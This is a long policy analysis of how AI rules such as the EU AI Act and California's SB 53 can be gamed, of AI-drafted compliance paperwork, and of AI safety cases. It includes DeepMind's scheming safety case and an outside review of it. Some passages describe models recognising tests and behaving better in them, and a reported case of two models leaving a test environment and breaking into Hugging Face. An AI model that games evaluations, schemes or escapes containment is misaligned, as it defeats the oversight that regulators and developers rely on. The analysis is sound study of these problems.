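Chinese companies also got round the controls by renting restricted chips in other countries, including Indonesia. The exporter had shipped the chips to a permitted country, and the Chinese customer used them over the internet. Smuggling, by contrast, is plain evasion. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some relabelled with the name of a fake company.

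### Counting the computation in a model

Regulators can buy a chip and measure it, but they usually have to rely on a developer's own figure for training computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate it. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For many language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

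operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 60% of the EU threshold.

Suppose a company wants this model to perform like a much larger one. It first trains a "teacher" with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes six times the threshold. It then uses the teacher to write a trillion tokens of training text for the smaller model, but doesn't sell the teacher. This way of passing on a large model's abilities is called distillation. Writing the text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 operations. Under the guidelines, the company doesn't have to count the computation used to train the teacher.

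| Work | Operations used (× 10^24) | Operations counted (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 60 | 0 |
| Writing the training text | 2 | 2 |
| Training the smaller model | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 68 | 8 |

The threshold is 10 on this scale, so the smaller model stays below it. Under the guidelines, if the teacher wrote ten trillion tokens and the company kept only the best trillion, the company would have to count the compute used to write all ten trillion. That would add 20 instead of 2 and put the model well over the threshold. But if the company made the text public, it could leave out the compute used to write it.

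The guidelines also let a company use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. Read literally, this would allow a company to report 9 × 10^24 when it believed it had used 11.7 × 10^24. The Act contains no such margin, so a court might well reject that reading.

The distillation plan could fail too. The same guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's life, and they mention distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. The Commission could argue that the teacher and the smaller model are one model. It could also argue that the teacher is on the market, because the guidelines count models as on the market if they are used internally for processes essential to providing a product.

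More importantly, exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model that matches the most advanced ones has systemic risk however little computation it took, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. Staying below the threshold therefore mainly changes who has to act first. A company above it must notify the Commission within two weeks and, if it wants an exemption, supply evidence that its model is an exception. If the company stays below it, the Commission may have to discover the model's abilities and make the case for designation itself.

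California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer gains more by staying below it. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the teacher would be over California's limit and the smaller model under it. The company would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the teacher, but it could argue that the smaller model, the only one it sold, needed no report of its own. New York's legislature anticipated this problem, and the bill it passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

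Thresholds based on training computation can miss strong models even when no one is gaming them. By DeepSeek's published figures, training V3 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, largely because the model uses a small share of its parameters for each token. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, an Institute for Law & AI paper, says that reasoning models have complicated the link between training computation and ability. It also notes that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when that threshold was proposed in 2023, and that the price keeps falling. Some recent proposals therefore use a company's total AI spending, which would make the distillation plan pointless.

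European governments have worried more about the threshold catching too many models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare local companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had written its safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A higher threshold would let 36 staff concentrate on the strongest models, but it would also give companies more room to stay below it.

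### Who counts as the developer, and what counts as a new model

Companies often adapt a model that someone else built. Under the EU guidelines, a company that does this takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third as much computation as the original training.

Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Company B, acting independently, trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24, slightly less than a third of A's total. The finished model has taken 11.9 × 10^24 operations, which is over the threshold, but by these numbers neither company has the heavier duties. The guidelines give no method for adding up a series of modifications by different companies.

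The one-third test is also a poor measure of danger, because a company can strip out a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. It can still hold the second company responsible for a smaller change if that change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Company A cannot avoid responsibility by hiring B to do the work, because anything done on A's behalf counts as A's.

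The meaning of "new model" also affects deadlines. Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Commission wanted safety duties to apply through every update, so the guidelines treat an updated model as the same one. A company could therefore keep improving an old model under the later deadline, as long as it didn't start a new main training run. This gap closes in August 2027, and a model that old will become steadily less competitive.

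In California, a developer faces the heavier duties only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But a laboratory funded by investors could train a very powerful model, sell almost nothing, and never have to publish a safety framework.

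### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the state doesn't decide how much risk is too much.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies similar freedom. Under the code, each company defines tiers of risk, says what it will do when a model reaches each tier, and explains what level of risk it will accept. The company also chooses the "trigger points" at which it runs extra tests during development, such as a date or an amount of training.

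A company can therefore comply more easily by promising less. If one developer promises to delay release whenever a model could help a novice make a weapon, and another promises to do so only if the model could help a novice cause mass casualties, the second has fewer chances to break its promise. Careful, detailed frameworks create the most legal risk for the companies that write them. Lehman also set the rules for its own Repo 105 deals, but an AI company now has to answer to the state if it breaks the rules it wrote.

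In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI may have been honestly explaining what it meant. But because it wrote the rule, it knows best what the rule was meant to do, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

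The EU code limits this freedom. Companies must assess four named dangers, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their frameworks must be "state of the art", which lets the Commission compare a weak framework with those of rival companies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the framework. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to reduce risks, and a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than another is exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

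### What counts as an incident

Reporting duties depend on what counts as an incident and when the company is considered to have known about it. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The same is true of losing control of a model. A company could therefore suffer a serious theft and have nothing to report under that heading. The EU guidelines are broader and cover serious security breaches whether or not anyone is hurt, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

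SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge. California's reporting deadline is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's general deadline is 72 hours, and the EU code allows two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an event was an incident can still claim to have reported it promptly after "discovering" it.

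In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026). His complaint shows how little the EU may know about an incident until the company discloses it, though it doesn't show that OpenAI missed a deadline or avoided a duty. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

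### Required tests

The AI Act requires companies to test models that pose systemic risk, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. How well a model does depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails at a hacking task in one attempt may succeed with better tools, more time, or extra training. A company could therefore make a model look weaker than it is by keeping the testing budget low.

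The EU code requires testers to use methods at least as good as the state of the art and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It also requires independent outside evaluators, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: a company has shown that its model is comparably safe to another, or it could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company could exploit the second exception by offering evaluators poor terms and then reporting that none had accepted. But the exception is hard to remove for now, because the Commission itself describes the market for outside evaluators as still developing.

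Even an honest, well-funded test is less informative if the model can detect that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic and OpenAI described signs of this in their own models in November.

A safety test can become almost useless if dangerous models recognise it and behave well. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Safe models always pass the test, and dangerous models fail it 80% of the time when they don't recognise it. If they never recognise it, 20 of them pass, and about 2% of the 920 models that pass are dangerous, down from 10% before the test. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test 95% of the time and always behave well when they do. Then 96 of them pass, and almost 10% of the 996 models that pass are dangerous, nearly the same share as before the test.

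The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case its behavior in tests is still a fair guide to its behavior elsewhere. The problem arises when a model can tell tests from ordinary work and behaves better in tests.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test, but a language model can recognise an evaluation without anyone programming it to. Models learn from text that includes discussions of AI testing, and test scenarios often look artificial. A company can therefore run every required test, report the results truthfully, and still give the regulator weak evidence. The EU code requires methods that minimise deception by the model during testing, but such methods may not exist.

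### Documented gaming and the rules that leave little room

Of the examples above, only the chip redesigns and the use of rented chips abroad are well documented, and the people who gamed the rules in those cases did not need AI. The dispute over OpenAI's framework could reflect creative compliance or an honest disagreement. The distilled model, the two companies that share a training run and the late incident report are possible under the rules, but no public evidence shows that a company has used any of them to escape a duty.

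That is only slightly reassuring, because the Commission has had little time to look. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

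Some requirements would be hard to game even with a clever adviser. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it sells a model, and either it has done so or it hasn't. A company also can't get a model out of the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission judges how capable the model is and treats safeguards as part of the company's duties.

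Thresholds also work well when a company is far above them. A developer that trains its best model with 5 × 10^26 operations has used fifty times the EU limit, and no choice of estimation method will bring that figure below the limit. The developer could get below it only by selling a different model, and if that model were just as capable, the Commission could still designate it.

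## What happens when AI writes the compliance documents

A developer far above a threshold can't avoid the duties that apply there, but it writes most of the documents meant to show that it has met them. Language models can draft these in minutes. Some legal scholars expect this to make strict regulation affordable, but regulators could also end up learning less from the documents even as they have more of them to read.

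### The case for nearly free compliance

Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will soon bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. Ohm's definition of this cost covers paperwork in a broad sense, including interpreting the law, assessing risks and writing reports, but not changing what a company or agency does. For example, a police force that may no longer use facial recognition still has to find another way to investigate crimes, even if AI makes its paperwork almost free.

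Ohm goes through the EU's AI Act to show how much compliance work AI could do. The Act is as long as a typical novel, and a team of lawyers would need weeks to organise its requirements, while a language model can summarise it in seconds. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score credit, must record a system's purpose, design and training data and write instructions for users. Models can draft all of this, make training videos for staff and write some of the code for security checks, though Ohm expects cybersecurity to need human experts for now.

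If Ohm is right, opponents of a new rule could no longer object to its paperwork costs, and small companies could comply as cheaply as large ones. AI might even expand what the law requires. Ohm describes a German copyright case in which website owners could opt out of data mining only in a "machine readable" form. The Hamburg court reasoned that ordinary terms of service could qualify, because current AI can read them.

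Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI makes too many mistakes for routine compliance work, governments have even more reason to regulate it. That reply doesn't cover a model good enough to write a convincing report for a company that doesn't want an accurate one. But Ohm also warns that lawmakers who stop worrying about paperwork may write rules too complex for people to understand, creating "warrens of arbitrage, fraud, and unfair competition".

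### Laws that wait until compliance is cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier predict that automation will leave larger compliance costs than Ohm predicts. AI can't guard a data centre, for example, or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model's weights. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, and they propose a compromise called an automatability trigger. Lawmakers would pass a safety law now, but it would take effect only once AI could do the compliance work cheaply and accurately.

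Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that a tool existed that could identify those models. The tool would have to flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per check.

Those error rates look strict, but a company that wanted to pass could use the tool repeatedly. Suppose it made 20 slightly different versions of a dangerous model and checked each one. If every version had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The checks would cost $200,000, while the law applies only to models that took more than $10 million of computing to train. Real errors wouldn't be independent, but a company could improve its odds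 by learning from each result.

Timing is also a problem, because a government opposed to regulation could delay the secretary's finding. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version by the same pair, concedes this. It also argues that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. A specialised biology model might be an exception, since it could help design a pathogen without being able to automate compliance.

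O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance tools. Regulators might inspect these companies less often, or presume that they complied unless someone proved otherwise. A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it. However, regulators would often need an inspection to discover this, and they might be inspecting these companies less often.

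### What costly paperwork tells a regulator

A document can be informative partly because it is hard to produce. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. If a degree is much harder for weak workers to earn than for strong ones, employers can learn about a worker's ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful.

Suppose it costs a safe firm 1 unit to produce convincing safety paperwork and an unsafe firm 5, and approval is worth 3 to either. The unsafe firm spends more because it must invent the test results and records that the safe firm already has, and keep the story consistent. Now suppose AI cuts both costs tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.5.

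| | Safe firm | Unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of paperwork before AI | 1 | 5 |
| Gain from applying before AI | 2 | −2 |
| Cost of paperwork with AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gain from applying with AI | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Suppose 80 of 100 firms are safe. Before AI, only the safe firms apply, so the regulator receives 80 convincing applications and can approve them all. With AI, all 100 firms apply, and the regulator can infer only that each applicant has an 80% chance of being safe, which it already knew before reading the applications. If it approves them all, 20 of the approved firms will be unsafe.

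The regulator could ask for more paperwork, but it would have to demand between six and thirty times as much to deter unsafe firms without also deterring safe ones. At ten times as much, a safe firm would again pay 1, so the savings Ohm predicts would disappear, and officials would have ten times as much to read. This works only if AI cuts both firms' costs in the same proportion. If AI is especially good at inventing consistent records, the unsafe firm's cost might also fall to 0.1, and then no amount of paperwork would deter it without also deterring the safe firm.

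Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, found that AI is already fairly good at this kind of invention. They had a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems. Lawyers, law graduates and law students rated how plausible each excerpt was as something a large company might give its assessors, and the median score was 4 out of 5. These were only excerpts, and the raters did not have to tell them apart from real documents. But the excerpts scored this well even though the researchers had designed most of them to reveal a breach of the Act, which a company seeking approval would leave out.

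The example also leaves out a benefit of cheaper paperwork. A small, safe firm without a compliance department might have faced a cost of 4 and never applied. With AI, its cost would fall to 0.4 and it would apply, so the regulator would no longer exclude it by accident.

### When job applications became cheap

Something similar has already happened on Freelancer.com, an online job market where applicants name a price and write a short proposal. In April 2023, the site gave some applicants a tool that writes the proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before AI tools became common, a well-tailored proposal improved a worker's chances about as much as bidding $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market where employers could learn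 nothing from proposals, they hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same site responded. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages over the following five months, which suggests that employers adapted quite well.

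AI regulators may find it harder to adapt. An employer who chooses badly for a small job loses little and can leave a bad rating. A regulator may have only a short record to judge a developer by, and one wrong approval could do lasting harm. Relying on reputation also favours established companies, so it would hurt some of the start-ups that Ohm expects cheap compliance to help.

### Evidence that text alone cannot supply

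When AI can write compliance documents with no effort, evidence is still useful if it is harder for an unsafe firm to produce than for a safe one. Outside test results are one example, because an unsafe model is more likely to fail. A record of past incidents is another, if someone other than the company keeps it. An insurer's willingness to cover a system is also some evidence of safety, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong.

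An expensive requirement doesn't necessarily distinguish safe firms from unsafe ones. A six-month waiting period, for example, costs both about the same, so it reveals little unless someone uses the time to test the model. Ohm points out that AI can't fully automate a duty to have a board or oversight committee review a decision. But AI could write convincing minutes of a review that barely took place.

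Penalties can restore the difference. In the example, an unsafe firm gains 2.5 by applying with AI-written paperwork, so a fine of 25 for false statements would deter it if the chance of being caught were above 10%. To catch a false statement, someone has to compare the document with the company's systems. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want software to check compliance continuously, but note that some of the information will come from untrusted suppliers. Checking that information without direct access to the data or model is still an unsolved problem.

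### Meta's risk reviews

Companies are already automating compliance work. In September, the start-up investor Y Combinator (2026) listed 71 compliance companies in its directory, some of which sell AI agents to compliance teams. The list shows that investors expect demand for such products, but not how many businesses use them.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers previously had to approve a new feature before it reached billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. It can ask for a human review, but no longer gets one by default.

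Ohm cites this plan as a sign that cheap compliance is coming. Meta has had to review its products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the plan changes how it does those reviews without removing the legal duty to do them. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. The campaign group EPIC objects that AI cannot accurately assess such risks.

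The report gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the new reviews are worse. The most likely weak point is the questionnaire, because a team could answer every question truthfully but describe its feature in whatever way leads to the fewest requirements. A former Meta director told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta was also moving more of its review of posts and adverts to language models, though this is separate from its review of new products.

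### Compliance as ritual

The same former director said that some of Meta's earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Social scientists noticed this pattern long before language models existed. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating anti-discrimination policies, compliance offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these measures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, often without asking whether the measures reduced discrimination.

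Michael Power, an accounting scholar, found something similar in Britain. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often examined an organisation's own system of controls instead of the work itself, so organisations put effort into controls that an auditor could check.

This research weakens the signalling argument. If paperwork was already a ritual, it did not separate safe firms from unsafe ones very well, and having AI write it would save money without losing much information. But the research also weakens the case for the reward O'Keefe and Frazier propose for using approved tools. A regulator that presumes a company is compliant because it has the right software could repeat the mistake Edelman saw judges make with grievance procedures.

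Even paperwork done as a formality can be useful, because someone has to look at the product to write about it. An employee who spends two weeks on a risk assessment may notice a danger and object to the launch. If a model writes the assessment from a questionnaire, the document may be better written, but no employee spends those two weeks examining the product.

### Error, padding, selective truth and falsehood

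AI-written documents can mislead in several ways, and better models won't fix all of them. Suppose a company runs ten tests of whether its model will help someone make a chemical weapon, and the model gives dangerous help in two of them.

| Fault | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Error | Nine passes, because the AI that drafted it misread a results file |
| Padding | The correct results, on page 312 of 400 |
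| Selective truth | An accurate account of eight tests and no mention of the other two |
| Falsehood | Ten passes, although the company knows about the failures |

Errors are still common in AI compliance work. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the specialists consistently beat the general systems. The test used the law as it stood on 1 May, but the EU changed some deadlines in July, during testing, so some answers that earned full marks may have been out of date.

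A model can also reach the right verdict without using the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five open models a case and the rule that governed it, then changed the rule. Deleting the rule changed only 5% of verdicts, replacing it with an unrelated rule changed 8%, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7%. Yet the four general-purpose models were right 90–92% of the time with the original rule. The researchers think most of the cases were easy enough to decide without it. Creative compliance depends on a rule's exact wording, so high accuracy on easy cases is little reassurance. All five models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

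*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model missing such a detail. The model classified a company as compliant because the company had published its outsourcing arrangements, but overlooked the rule's conditions about timing.

Models should make fewer errors as they improve, but those errors can still lean in one direction. Marino and colleagues asked models to rate the compliance of the invented documentation on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of 120 excerpts, but OpenAI's o3-mini rated compliance higher than the experts on 54% and lower on only 2%. A company might unintentionally make this imbalance worse, because it has more reason to look for mistakes that make it look bad than for mistakes in its favour.

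AI lets companies pad compliance documents with almost no effort, though a regulator could also use AI to find the important details buried in them. A fixed format would help too. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) found that the completeness and consistency of AI-drafted documents depended heavily on the prompt when the format was loosely defined, as it is for data protection impact assessments. The study used only a few hypothetical cases, but if the finding holds more widely, a company could try several prompts and submit the draft it liked best.

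Selective truth is much harder to detect, because a reader can't tell from the report that two failed tests were left out. Marino and Lane warn that a checker without all the relevant facts may wrongly find a system compliant. A rule could require companies to list every test, but a company might then call the two failures "exploratory runs" and argue that they were not tests. AI could help with this kind of creative compliance by suggesting the label and writing the justification.

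A company that lies in its compliance documents is engaged in evasion rather than creative compliance, and it risks much heavier penalties if someone finds the records. In March 2026, the anonymous article *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders deny this and say the posts rely on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

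According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers say that 493 of 494 security audit reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed. They say they found this by comparing notes as former customers and examining a leaked spreadsheet. If the allegation is true, the repeated mistakes made the copies easy to recognise, but a language model could have worded each report differently.

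## Safety cases drafted and reviewed by AI

Researchers are already testing language models as authors and reviewers of safety cases. A safety case should be harder to fake than an audit report, because the company has to explain why its evidence shows the system is safe, and a reader can challenge that explanation even if every fact in it is true. But language models can write explanations as easily as reports.

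### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a hospital drug pump is safe for patients, and divides it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence such as test results. It also includes arguments for why the evidence supports the narrow claims, and why those together support the broad one.

Engineers often draw all this as a diagram, most commonly in goal structuring notation (GSN), which gives each element its own shape.

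| Element | Shape | Example for a drug pump |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The pump does not give patients too much of a drug |
| Strategy (an argument) | Parallelogram | Consider each fault that could cause an overdose |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of 500 test infusions |

Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Diagrams help because real safety cases can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

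A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of the pump giving a double dose. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if the testers filled the pump with water, their results may not apply to thicker drugs, although the pump might still be safe. The authors can respond with better evidence or a narrower claim, or argue that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

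### Who asks for safety cases in AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and British regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. In AI they are mostly voluntary. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers of the most advanced AI have no established regulations or industry standards to derive specific safety requirements from.

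AI companies had published few safety cases by spring 2026. DeepMind published one in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Anthropic has published sketches of what a safety case might contain, and reports on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of those reports. There is little evidence yet of how an AI company would write a safety case if a regulator could block its product, so the best warning comes from aviation.

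### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, fuel most likely overflowed from a tank during mid-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

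The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning documents that satisfy a procedure without making anything safer.

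Haddon-Cave also criticised the military's habit of paying outside consultants to produce paperwork, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes. He wanted short, "home-grown" cases written by people who knew the equipment. A company that has a language model draft its safety case could repeat the consultants' mistake at a much lower price. But humans wrote all of the Nimrod case, slowly and at great expense, and that didn't guarantee that anyone had thought about the aircraft.

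### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances, such as how people are monitoring it. They used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

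DeepMind's safety case argues that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm, so a model that lacks either one can't cause it. The argument fails if a model can cause severe harm without one of them, and much of the outside criticism was about whether it can.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) make that criticism in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Each read it alone before they discussed it, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's views. They then checked the logic of every step, listed defeaters, and worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because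 people who write safety cases tend to look for confirmation that the system is safe.

The reviewers found an important gap in the support for the claim about stealth. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

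The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its assumption was about people who intend harm. But a saboteur could submit the same kind of faulty update, and the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary checks might let it through.

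The reviewers also thought Gemini's poor results gave moderate support to the claim that it lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. The tests recorded what the model did, so they couldn't distinguish a model without situational awareness from one that had it but didn't act on it. In real use, a model might also have tools, stored memories and information about its surroundings that make stealth and awareness easier.

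### What the reviewers did not have

The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published with the case.

| Missing information | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm | The reviewers had to invent a threshold before they could test the claim |
| Whether the "system" included tools and memory | The tests might not apply to the product people used |
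| What "internal deployment" meant | It could mean DeepMind, or all of Google with about 185,000 employees |
| How human oversight worked | The argument about stealth depended on it |
| How long the case would remain valid | DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that it said the model lacked |

They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had only published it as research. This affects how fair their criticism is, because they judged the case by the standards of a release decision. They praised its clarity, called it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing AI models, and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

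Barrett and colleagues report that the team raised many of their later concerns, at least as initial doubts, when they first read the case. They also report that members with more relevant experience spotted more of these problems. So good reviewers can find serious weaknesses quickly, but documenting them properly takes much longer. If ten companies each submitted four such cases a year, one round of review at this pace would take 160 person-months, or about 13 full-time reviewers. That is more than a third of the 36 people in the EU's unit for evaluating models.

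### Weaknesses that AI safety cases share

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of its methods. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a product and revise it until the product is retired. AI researchers usually write theirs after training, and argue that a model is safe to release because tests have found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers use testing as only one part of their argument, which also relies on decisions made throughout an engine's development.

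They also criticise a published outline of a safety case for cyberattacks because it places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. DeepMind's assumption about human oversight, by contrast, came with an explanation but very little evidence.

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example in GSN, with the top goal that an advanced AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The example covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Even if a company dealt with both completely, the top goal wouldn't follow, since the system might still help with a major cyberattack. They present the diagram only as an illustration, but it shows how easily readers could miss a gap in a neatly structured argument.

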